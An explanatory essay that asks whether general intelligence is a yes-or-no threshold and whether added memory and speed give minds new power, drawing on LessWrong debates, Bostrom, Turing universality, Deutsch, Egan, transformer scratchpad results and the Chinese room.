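# Is general intelligence a yes-or-no property, and can more memory and speed add a new kind of power?

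## What exactly is in dispute?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many unrelated fields, including unfamiliar ones. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether it comes in degrees without any upper limit or is a property that a mind either has or lacks. The question took on practical importance when people began discussing superintelligence, meaning a mind, probably an artificial one, that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject often say that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to ants. That comparison could be close to literally true if intelligence has no upper limit, but if there is only one threshold and humans have already crossed it, the comparison is wrong or at least needs a different defence.

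### The 2022 exchange

In September 2022, a user called DragonGod posted an unusually clear version of the argument on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and AI. *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid?* (2022) objects to the comparisons with ants and earthworms. DragonGod argued that the human brain seems to be a "universal learner", roughly a mind that can eventually learn anything another mind can learn. DragonGod accepted that no human can grasp some ideas unaided, but apparently only because they are too large to hold in mind all at once, and a pen or a laptop can help with that. On this view, complex language, mathematics and abstraction mark an abrupt change between the honeybee and the human, and no second change of that sort lies ahead. A superintelligence might think faster, hold more in mind and concentrate for longer, but it would still be something like an immensely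 smart person.

DragonGod also considered the objection that an ant's nervous system may have computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. If so, even a simple nervous system can be universal, and universality does not make humans special. DragonGod answered that nobody can teach an ant to use this ability, so its software is not universal even if its hardware is. People can learn to use universality, and they worked out the idea for themselves.

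The most useful reply to DragonGod's post came from a commenter who agreed with nearly all of it. The commenter wrote that general intelligence is a "yes/no binary", that reasonably smart humans have it, and that there is no higher level. They defined it as the ability to simulate any mathematical structure, compress such structures into abstractions that take up little memory, and solve problems using those abstractions. They disagreed with DragonGod about improvements the post had treated as "merely quantitative": a larger working memory, a larger long-term memory, faster processing and freedom from biases and instincts. The commenter argued that evolution had left all of these about as low as they could be in a species that still managed to build a civilisation. They added that most people act from habit most of the time and do not use their general intelligence at all. On this view, the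 ant analogy fails as an account of how the two minds work, but the commenter still thought it a "pretty good comparison of levels of effective cognitive power", meaning what a mind can achieve with a given amount of time and resources.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong essay on AI safety, shows in more detail how someone can hold both halves of that position. It treats the core procedure of general intelligence as equally general wherever it occurs. Minds that have it can still differ in how much computing power it gets, how often they use it, how easily instinct overrides it and how skilled they are at directing it. The essay's example is early humans, who had brains of modern size for thousands of years before anyone started a civilisation.

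### Four claims

People who argue about this tend to defend or attack a whole package. It contains four claims:

- A threshold exists. Minds on one side of it can in principle learn anything that any mind can learn, and minds on the other side cannot.
- Humans are over the threshold.
- Nothing higher exists. No further step would put another mind above humans in the way that humans are above honeybees.
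- Differences above the threshold therefore matter little.

The threshold view includes every claim on this list except the one that the remaining differences matter little. People usually present that claim as a consequence of the others, but it does not follow from them. Two minds could both be over the threshold, with no higher threshold above them, and one could still solve in a second a problem that takes the other a century. The conclusion that a superintelligence would matter little therefore requires a further premise about how much extra memory and speed can achieve. DragonGod offered one, suspecting that much valuable thinking consists of searches that grow too quickly for extra resources to help much. The commenter accepted the whole threshold view but rejected the conclusion.

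DragonGod did not hold to that conclusion very firmly either. In a follow-up question a day later, DragonGod accepted that extra memory, speed and parallel thought would give an AI a considerable advantage, and might let it solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries. But DragonGod still doubted that an AI could solve anything that human civilisation would never solve.

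Other critics object earlier in the argument, to the idea of a "universal learner" itself. One reader of DragonGod's post asked whether the term describes a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what IQ the property begins. If no sharp line divides the human population, this reader argued, then either no human is a universal learner or the property is fuzzy. If it is fuzzy, some other mind might have more of it than the smartest human does. Another reader noted that universal computing machines have a rigorous mathematical theory, and had never heard of a comparable proof for universal learners.

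Others accept some kind of threshold but think it explains very little. In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a debate about the alignment essay, one critic agreed that universality is binary but denied that general intelligence as a whole is. The critic expected a mind to become universal when some smoothly rising quantity, such as the generality of its learned rules of thumb, passes a certain level. On this view, a mind can cross the threshold without any sudden jump in what it can do. A different commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* pointed out that the threshold for universality in computing is so low that very minimal systems meet it, and that there is no higher one. This commenter saw no binary property of intelligence "left for us to unlock".

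Whether humans are over the threshold depends a good deal on which humans one means. A sceptic in the 2022 thread claimed to know people who would never understand decimal points however long they studied, and inferred that only a small fraction of humanity could be universal learners. DragonGod's wording is open to this objection because it shifts between groups. The post begins with the median human and soon moves to an intelligent human with enough motivation and resources, while the follow-up question is about human civilisation as a whole. These claims need separate evidence, since a civilisation could master quantum physics even if its median member could not.

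The claim that nothing higher exists is hard to test, because a person who could never grasp something might not notice that anything was missing. One commenter made this point by quoting DragonGod's statement that there seems to be nothing a determined human cannot grasp, and signing it "a human". Another described a person in a simulated universe with eternal youth, unlimited resources and a copy of everything humanity has ever written. A superintelligence would find the way out by trying the few thousand options most obvious to it, and the commenter asked whether the person could be sure of ever finding it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram treats the matter as open. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he asks what qualitatively new abilities might come with a brain of 100 trillion neurons, and notes that artificial neural networks seem to have passed a sequence of thresholds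 in capability as they grew. If thresholds do come in a sequence, there may be more beyond the one humans crossed.

### Two senses of "cannot"

Several of these disagreements come from the word "cannot". For example, practically no one can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, but a patient person who knows the times tables can do it on paper. The method taught in school takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions, which at three seconds a step comes to a little over four hours. A laptop can do the same multiplication in less than a millionth of a second.

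Two minds differ in principle when one can do something that the other could not do with any amount of time and external memory. The laptop and the person with paper do not differ in this way, since both can reach the same answer. Two minds differ in practice when one can do something that the other cannot do within realistic limits on time, effort and materials. Suppose someone needs a million of these products by tomorrow morning. The laptop would finish in about a second, while a clerk working two thousand hours a year would need about two thousand years.

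An ant, by contrast, could not follow the procedure with any amount of time or paper. Computing theory offers a clearer example in the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no memory that it can extend. For any such machine, some numbers are too long for it to multiply, however long it runs. A Turing machine, which has fixed rules and an unlimited tape to write on, can multiply numbers of any length. DragonGod used this comparison to explain what kind of superiority over the human brain was supposed to be impossible.

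DragonGod's main thesis concerns differences in principle, while much of the opposition to it concerns differences in practice. One commenter in the thread noticed this, and said DragonGod was asking whether an artificial mind could have thoughts that no human could reach even after a billion years of trying. The commenter had no idea of the answer and did not think it had practical consequences. Others made the related point that speed and resources matter because real minds never have the unlimited time and memory of a Turing machine.

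What counts as a realistic budget is a matter of judgement. In a follow-up question, DragonGod allowed human civilisation the whole lifetime of the universe, which is so long that the question is almost about differences in principle again. An inventor racing a rival to a patent may have a few months.

### The four quantities

The same multiplication shows what the commenter's four "merely quantitative" advantages are.

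Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. It fails first when someone tries the sum without paper, because they have to remember fifty rows of partial results until the end.

Long-term memory is the store of facts, skills and patterns that a mind keeps and can recall. Here it supplies the times tables. A larger store would shorten the work. Someone who knew by heart the product of every pair of two-digit numbers could treat each 50-digit number as 25 two-digit numbers, and would need 625 multiplications instead of 2,500. This is called chunking, or packing several items into one familiar unit so that they take up less working memory. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives examples from outside arithmetic, such as a chess player who thinks of a long series of moves as one strategy, or an economist who treats a mass of traders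 as a market.

Processing speed is the number of mental steps a mind can take in a given time. The difference between four hours and a millionth of a second is mostly a difference in processing speed.

A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, unlike a random slip such as a forgotten carry. The commenter grouped biases with instincts, presumably because both can keep a person from doing what they would choose after careful reasoning. A clerk who checks surprising answers but accepts those that look about right has a bias, while the urge to give up after the second hour is closer to an instinct.

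### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn a different distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked in what ways a mind might surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do.

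Speed and collective organisation are not interchangeable. As the guide points out, a person who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Collective organisation helps more with the million multiplications, which two thousand clerks could share and finish in a year.

Both forms are relevant only to the claim that differences above the threshold matter little. Neither requires an ability that humans lack, so someone who firmly believes the threshold view can expect a sped-up human, or a very large and well-organised group of people, to achieve things that no existing person or institution could.

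Quality superintelligence is harder to place, because it may or may not contradict the claim that nothing higher exists. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which suggests that it does. But he also compares it to the gap between people who have a certain cognitive capability and people who lack it, and the guide's definition refers only to what humans cannot do "in practice". Suppose a mind with an enormous working memory could see at a glance a connection that a person would need several lifetimes of notes to piece together. That mind would count as a quality superintelligence under the definition without contradicting the threshold view. Only a mind with ideas that humans could never reach, whatever their resources, would refute the claim that nothing higher exists.

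Bostrom also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually lead to the others. This gives some support to DragonGod's thesis that humans can grasp anything another mind can grasp. A speed superintelligence is by definition only a fast human, so if it could reach everything a quality superintelligence can, an ordinary human with enough time presumably could too. But it might do so by building a quality superintelligence and asking it for the answer, whereas DragonGod's thesis requires that humans be able to grasp the answer themselves.

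## Why think there is no level of intelligence above the human one?

The claim that no higher level exists is usually based on a result from the theory of computation. Computing machines come in levels of power, and a Turing machine is much more powerful than a finite automaton. But nobody knows how to build a machine that exceeds the Turing machine in the same way, and supporters of the threshold view suspect that minds follow the same pattern.

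### From brackets to universal machines

Bracket matching shows the difference between a finite automaton and a Turing machine. The string "(()())" is balanced because every opening bracket has a closing partner in the right order, while "(()" and "())(" are not. Suppose a finite automaton with ten internal states reads the string one character at a time. Each character moves it from one state to another, and its answer depends only on the state it ends in.

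Suppose the automaton reads only opening brackets. It has ten states, but there are eleven possible counts from zero to ten brackets, so it must be in the same state after two different counts. If those counts are three and seven, for example, it will give the same answer in both cases when seven closing brackets follow. Only the string with seven opening brackets is balanced, so one of those answers is wrong. The same reasoning works for any number of states. An automaton with k states makes a mistake by the time the brackets are nested k deep, so adding states can delay the mistake but not prevent it.

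A Turing machine with a handful of states can check whether a string of brackets of any length is balanced. It moves right until it finds a closing bracket, crosses it out, moves back to the nearest remaining opening bracket, crosses that out too, and repeats. If it looks for an opening bracket and finds none, or if one is left over at the end, the string is not balanced. Longer strings require no extra rules, because the machine records its progress on the tape.

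In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. The tape of this universal machine holds a description of another machine's rules and a copy of that machine's tape. The universal machine repeatedly looks up which rule applies and makes the change on the copy. Modern computers are computationally universal in the same sense, as Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains.

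People often summarise this by saying that any universal machine can simulate any other, only slower. The slowdown is usually modest between two ordinary computers, but it can be enormous in other cases. The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer with n quantum bits on an ordinary computer is to store 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 quantum bits, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. This difference is very large, but it is still only a practical one.

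### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

Turing's result about universal machines covers only Turing machines. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" computation. "Effective" is a technical term here. As the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and without any insight. Long multiplication and crossing out brackets are examples. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the idea of an effective method is informal. Mathematicians accept it largely because several very different attempts to make the idea precise, including one by Turing and one by Alonzo Church, pick out the same computations.

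The Church-Turing thesis does not show that a computer can do whatever a mind does, since thinking might not consist of following exact instructions. Copeland calls it the "Church-Turing fallacy" to infer from the thesis that mental processes are computations. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes being astonished to find this mistake in their own encyclopedia entry on AI, which claimed that if the thesis is correct, computers can reproduce mental processes. Massimo Pigliucci (2013) quotes Copeland on the related myth that Turing proved a universal machine can simulate any machine whatever, and adds that prominent philosophers of mind such as Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland share the confusion.

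Extending the argument from Turing machines to minds requires a claim about physics. In his essay *Creative blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, claims that a computer program can in principle emulate, in any desired detail, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. If he is right and the brain is a physical object, a computer could emulate a brain. In a passage discussed in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says this principle was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s from the quantum theory of computation. The proof holds only if the physics it assumes is correct, but most scientists who study the brain would probably accept the conclusion.

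Deutsch's principle implies that computers can match brains. The threshold view also requires that people can match any other mind. Like the clerk described earlier, a person with enough paper can work through the steps of any Turing machine by hand. So if every possible mind is a computation, a person could in principle work through the steps of any mind's thinking, though they would not necessarily understand the thoughts.

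### Aaronson's slow motion

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) used this result to argue against a popular picture of superintelligence. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that people would transcend biology and upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AIs were possible, but not that they would be as far beyond human comprehension as humans are beyond that of dogs or snails. He argued that the same intuition would lead one to expect some model of computation as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. That expectation is mistaken, because machines beyond a certain threshold can all simulate one another.

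Aaronson granted that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than the rest of us would be impressive. But he thought ordinary people could still follow a history made by such minds if they played it in "extreme slow motion". At that ratio, one day of the fast mind's thinking would take more than 27 years to follow. He conceded that the difference in practice would be vast, so his point is about differences in principle.

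Aaronson's comparison gives a good reason not to assume a gap above us just because there is one below us, but it is much weaker as evidence that there is no gap above us. He describes his fast thinker as a human with a higher clock rate, so the example doesn't cover minds that think in a different way. To rule those out, he would need to show that the limit on what machines can compute is also a limit on what minds can understand.

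### Egan's notebook

The science fiction writer Greg Egan took that further step, though only as a suspicion. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the philosopher Russell Blackford asked him about the blows science has dealt to human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought this process had a limit. He believed humans had crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing" with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

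Egan illustrated the point with an Amiga 500, a home computer he had owned since 1988. He said he could program it to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would need more than a thousand to hold one gigabyte. Egan suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know far more, but they would use the same basic set of general-purpose tools. With enough patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

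Egan's one exception was that the Amiga could not respond to outside events in real time. That is a large exception for a mind, because much of what minds do is respond to events before it is too late.

Readers of Blackford's post raised further doubts. One said it was no great comfort to be able to understand all the thoughts of Edward Witten, a leading theoretical physicist, given arbitrary amounts of time, when our time is limited. The same reader pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on identical hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, which means it can expect to score about ten points for every one Chessmaster scores. So two machines can be equally universal while one runs a much better program, and the Amiga comparison doesn't guarantee that humans have the better program. Another reader objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors,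 so by Egan's argument they too should be able to understand us.

### Deutsch's dilemma

In his book The Beginning of Infinity (2011), Deutsch offers more than an analogy. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that this cannot be so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

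1. Suppose that another being understands something that humans cannot. Then humans lack either speed and memory or something else.
2. If they lack speed and memory, computers can supply both, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
3. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then part of the world is not explicable.
4. To claim that part of the world is not explicable is in effect to appeal to the supernatural, and such appeals are arbitrary. Anyone who accepts one has no reason to reject the Greek myths.
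5. So no other being can understand something that humans cannot.

The third step is the weak point, because something that one kind of mind cannot explain may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but it is not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees lack the general ability to explain things that humans have, but whether that human ability is unlimited is exactly what he and Rees disagree about. Deutsch's complaint about arbitrariness works better against someone who fills the inaccessible realm with particular gods or forces. Rees said only that some truths might be out of our reach, and he did not use them to explain anything.

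Deutsch returned to the argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and divided it into hardware and software parts. He said a brain's only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people can extend both to match any other entity. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

He also considered whether an alien might have special hardware for concepts that humans lack. He answered that such hardware could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. For example, someone born without the part of the brain needed for love could feel love with such a device.

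But allowing an implant is much more generous than allowing pencil and paper. If the implant supplies a missing ability, a person without it may still lack that ability. Deutsch also said that apes could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to their neurons. By that standard an ape's brain is also good enough, so software, not hardware, must explain why humans are over the threshold and apes are not.

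### The jump to universality

Deutsch's account of the software begins with a "jump to universality", in which a small improvement turns a limited system into an unlimited one. In one of his examples, a number system that gives each quantity its own symbol can't express a quantity that has no symbol, but with place value, ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations in general, and that they could then in principle reach any explanation. He calls this ability explanatory universality, and expects AI to acquire it in a jump too. He thinks chatbots that gradually get better at imitating people are on a different path, because imitation comes in degrees.

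Deutsch distinguishes explanatory universality from computational universality. An ordinary laptop already has the computational kind, but it does not come up with new theories of physics. On his account, it lacks the right program. In *Creative blocks* he says that what sets human brains apart is qualitatively different from all other functions, and that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify other things they want a program to do. Deutsch (2019) also writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of our species' history, though not because of any inadequacy in their brains.

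With this distinction, Deutsch can answer the objection that laptops and earthworms ought to count as people, but he can no longer rely on the mathematics for support. Turing proved that universal machines can simulate one another, but nobody has proved that a mind that can create some explanations can create all of them. In the book, Deutsch calls it a guess that every AI would be a universal explainer. He allows that there may be other levels of universality in between, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. If such levels exist, humans could be on one of them.

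Patel made a similar point with the example of a cat that opens a door. The cat has never seen another cat do it, but it climbs onto a counter, jumps at the handle and finds out whether the door opens. Patel thought this looked like a limited form of creativity, and if creativity can be limited in cats, it might be limited in humans too. Deutsch replied that the cat isn't being creative, because its genes contain a very sophisticated program that also happens to work on door handles. By contrast, he considers people creative when they tell each other a story about a wolf around a campfire, even though this requires far less sophisticated programming than the behaviour of an actual wolf. Deutsch can therefore still hold that general intelligence is a yes-or-no property, but his reply depends on a way to tell creativity from sophisticated instinct, and he says that nobody yet knows how to specify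 creativity.

Patel also said that more than a fifth of American adults cannot do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could ever explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they came to want to and learned the culture the subject belongs to. He said a difference affecting so many people must be in software. But when Patel brought up the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, Deutsch conceded that a hardware explanation might be true.

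### The finite-memory objection

A different criticism applies to Aaronson, Egan and Deutsch alike. Only a machine with unlimited memory can be universal in Turing's sense, and a brain has a finite number of neurons. If each neuron can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, then so can the brain, which makes it a finite automaton. On this view, no real mind makes the jump to universality.

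The premise is correct, and it applies to every laptop too. It matters less than it may seem, because a Turing machine also contains a finite automaton. The part that reads the tape and chooses the next move has a fixed number of states, and all the unlimited memory is on the tape. When someone checks nested brackets with pencil and paper, their brain acts as the fixed part and the paper acts as the tape, so they can handle far deeper nesting than they could follow in their head. Universality is therefore a property of the brain and notebook together, and Egan was right to include a notebook.

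This also explains why an earthworm with a notebook would not understand anything new. Unlike a person, a worm cannot serve as the fixed part of a Turing machine, because it cannot read marks, apply whatever rules it is given, and write down the result. DragonGod gave much the same answer about ants.

But this requirement is very low. Computer scientists have designed universal Turing machines with only four internal states and six symbols, whose rules fit in a table of 24 entries that a patient ten-year-old could follow. If so little is enough to be universal, then being universal is little evidence that someone could understand quantum theory, let alone the aliens' ideas.

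A notebook is also finite in practice, since paper, time and the matter in the universe all run out. A superintelligence would face the same kind of limit. It could not have an infinite tape either, so its advantage over humans would not be like a Turing machine's advantage over a finite automaton. It could still have much more memory and use it much faster.

### Transformers with and without written steps

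Computer scientists have worked out in detail what a notebook adds to one kind of machine, the transformer, which is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. A longer text adds more computation in parallel but no more layers, so the number of steps the transformer can take one after another stays the same. If it writes down intermediate steps before it answers, it can read each step back in and continue from there. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

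Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the power an idealised transformer gains from a scratchpad depends on how many steps it may write for an input of n tokens. The last row of the table comes from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

| Written steps allowed | What an idealised transformer can solve |
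|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that a Turing machine can solve with very little working space |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, and anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n |
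| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

Given an input of n tokens, a transformer that takes about n² intermediate steps can work out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. With no intermediate steps, or only about log n of them, it almost certainly cannot do this for every network. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million and log n is about 10.

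In the proof for the larger budgets, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, writing one step for each step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log in which each entry records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote.

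Some of the impossibility claims in the table depend on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although nearly everyone in the field believes it. If the two were equal, a scratchpad of polynomial length would add nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs use a slightly non-standard transformer, and they show what some setting of its parameters could do, but not that training would find that setting. The limits in the top row also don't carry over to brains. Signals can circulate in a brain for as long as someone keeps thinking, so a person can take many steps in sequence without writing them down.

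Experiments with transformers fit the theory fairly well. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle equivalent to tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects and reporting the final order. There are sixty possible answers, so guessing succeeds one time in sixty. Small transformers that had learned to write down the current order as they went solved the puzzle at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased these notes before the transformers answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Transformers trained to answer without notes solved only short series, though those with more layers could manage somewhat longer ones.

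He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the models needed the written reasoning to think, because it often already states the answer, so erasing it can remove the answer as well as the work.

These results support the reply to the finite-memory objection, because they show that a fixed network with an unlimited scratchpad can do whatever a Turing machine can do. But they also show that two identical transformers can solve different problems if one is allowed ten written steps and the other a million, even though both would be universal if they could write without limit. Real models are always limited in this way because they can take in only a fixed amount of text at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a maximum of about 256,000 tokens.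 A person with a deadline and a finite notebook is similarly limited.

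## Could a person follow every step and still not understand?

With enough paper, a person could work through another mind's thinking step by step. Egan cited the similar case of his old Amiga as a reason to suspect that people could come to understand anything that any other mind understands. The main objection is that someone can carry out every step correctly and still not know what the process is about.

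### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle described such a case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the same shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't know what any of the messages mean.

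Searle was arguing against the claim that a computer would understand Chinese if it ran the right program. The roboticist Rodney Brooks applies the comparison to ChatGPT, which answered his question about the artist Ai Weiwei in what people told him was good Chinese. Searle's opponents usually reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Some opponents say that his head would then hold two minds, one of which knows Chinese.

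The objection to Egan works even if Searle is wrong that nothing in the room understands Chinese, because his opponents agree that the man doesn't understand it. One LessWrong commenter therefore accused Egan of using "we" in two senses. People might spend millions or billions of years emulating a superintelligence on paper, but the people turning the pages would not be the ones who understood.

A common estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ elementary operations per second, though estimates vary a great deal. At three seconds per operation, a person with a pencil would need about 95 million years to simulate one second of human thought. Each step would look like a small sum, and the person couldn't tell from it what the thought was about.

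Another comment in the same exchange defended Egan's claim as literally stated. If the notebook can be as large as the galaxy, a person can produce the ideas of any mind that a computer could simulate. They could do this without knowing which mind to simulate, by running every possible program. They would run one step of the first program, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on. This procedure eventually writes out everything any program can write, including the aliens' best physics textbook. But it also writes out a vast amount of nonsense, and someone who couldn't understand the textbook would have trouble picking it out.

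Egan could give a better reply. A person who can simulate an alien in a notebook can also ask it questions, so the alien could act as a teacher who never gets tired. That might help a lot. But a human student might still be unable to learn what the alien has to teach, which is the possibility the objection raised.

### A chimpanzee with a notebook

Another commenter objected to the universality argument by applying it to a chimpanzee. They had little doubt that someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper. The chimpanzee would only have to follow the 24 rules of a very small universal machine without losing its place. Nobody has shown that a chimpanzee can do this reliably, but the argument only requires that it be possible. If the training worked, the chimpanzee could carry out every step of a physicist's thinking about quantum theory without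 understanding it, and the gap between the two would be as large as before.

The same commenter gave the example of people who could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine but could never learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. They, too, could follow any procedure without being able to understand every subject.

Nobody can train an ant to follow written rules, but ants could still serve as components of a computer. Suppose an engineer built tiny corridors in which an ant following a scent trail opens one gate and closes another. With enough corridors and gates, the engineer could build a computer and run any program on it. No one would conclude that the ants had learned to do what the program does. Anyone who uses the universality argument to credit a person with understanding, because the person can serve as the working part of a universal machine, must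 also credit the chimpanzee and the ants.

A reader of one of DragonGod's posts made a related complaint, asking which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made about an ant shortly before humans took over the world. A defender of the threshold could answer that chimpanzees don't make arguments, which is the kind of difference they mean. That answer supports the claim that humans are over a threshold, but not the claim that it is the last one.

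### Can the learning version be checked?

DragonGod answered that an ant is not a universal learner, whatever its hardware can do. Deutsch's distinction between computational and explanatory universality serves the same purpose. If universality depends on what a mind can learn, the trained chimpanzee is no longer a counterexample, because it has learned 24 rules but no physics.

This version needs some way to tell learning from rule-following. In a discussion of Deutsch's book, one commenter gave the example of the Ackermann function, which repeats addition to get multiplication, repeats multiplication to get powers, and so on. Its values grow so fast that A(4,2) has 19,729 digits. The commenter said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time they could probably compute A(5,5), but that this has little to do with understanding the result. They also said that people can understand things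 they have never computed. For example, a student can see why the function grows so quickly without working out any of its larger values.

Another commenter in that discussion said that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what the symbols were for. Boolean logic is the set of rules for combining true and false statements that computer circuits are built on. If they had forgotten a rule, they could not have worked it out again and might not even have noticed that it was missing. This suggests a fairly practical test of understanding, in which an examiner checks whether a person can solve unfamiliar problems in a subject, notice mistakes and reconstruct a forgotten step.

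DragonGod's own definition is much harder to check. In the follow-up question, DragonGod admitted to having no rigorous definition, but described a universal learner roughly as one that "can eventually learn" any real-world subject that another agent can learn. Because of the word "eventually", no failure counts against the claim. A student who has not learned linear algebra after ten years might still learn it in the eleventh. One commenter held that a chimpanzee's brain is a universal learner to basically the same extent as a human's, and that chimpanzees fail to learn what a Turing machine is because of their lifespan, their working memory and the money that people are willing to spend on teaching them. DragonGod strongly disagreed, but the definition does not settle the matter, because it must allow the chimpanzee unlimited time as well.

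The phrase "real-world" causes a different problem. In a footnote, DragonGod suggested that "useful" might be a better word, because some organisms may do practical tasks that the human brain cannot effectively learn. DragonGod thought these tasks did not matter because they are not useful to humans. That may be so, but a definition that leaves out what humans can't learn makes it too easy to say that humans can learn everything.

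The obvious repair to the definition is to specify the subject, the teaching and materials, and the exam. For example, a researcher could give each student five years of teaching, any books and computers they wanted, and then a set of new problems. This condition can be checked, and it separates humans from chimpanzees, since many people would pass in linear algebra and no chimpanzee would. However, it measures a difference in practice. The definition allows that a different mind might pass after five minutes, or pass in subjects where every human student fails.

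### A model builder and a planner

Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, tried to say what such a learner has to contain. Ruthenis was also the commenter who told DragonGod that general intelligence is a "yes/no binary". In the debate under the essay, Ruthenis divided the ability into two parts:

- a model builder, which can construct a mathematical description of any environment, including an abstract or unfamiliar one
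- a planner, which can take any of those descriptions and use it to decide what to do.

Ruthenis calls the first part Turing-completeness, another name for computational universality, and uses "general intelligence" only for the second. Each is of little use without the other. A mind with only the model builder could form an accurate picture of a new situation but would have to learn by trial and error how to act on it. If it had only the planner, it would have no new models to plan with.

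Ruthenis illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Suppose you have forgotten everything about the game. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you would win easily, without needing to play hundreds of imaginary games first. You could work out from the rules that there are eight winning lines. The centre square is on four of them, each corner on three and each other square on two, so the centre is a good place to start. By contrast, Ruthenis thinks an animal that finds a new fruit has to taste it, and learns what the fruit is at the same time as it learns whether to eat it.

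This account explains what is missing in the Chinese room. If a note in Chinese warned the man that the building was on fire, he would copy out a sensible reply and stay in his chair. The room contains a description of the fire, but the man cannot use it in his own planning. Likewise, the chimpanzee's notebook might contain all of quantum theory, and the chimpanzee would still behave as it did before.

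It also suggests an experiment in which we describe an unfamiliar game or device in words and see whether the subject's first moves make sense. But the subject might succeed by adapting something it already knows. Ruthenis gives the example of a language model that reads that vulpnftj equals −1 and then has to work out 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name before. Ruthenis thought that the language models of the time did this by putting new details into ready-made procedures, and that a large enough collection of such procedures would be very hard to distinguish from general intelligence. An adult who has played other board games might do well at noughts and crosses for a similar reason.

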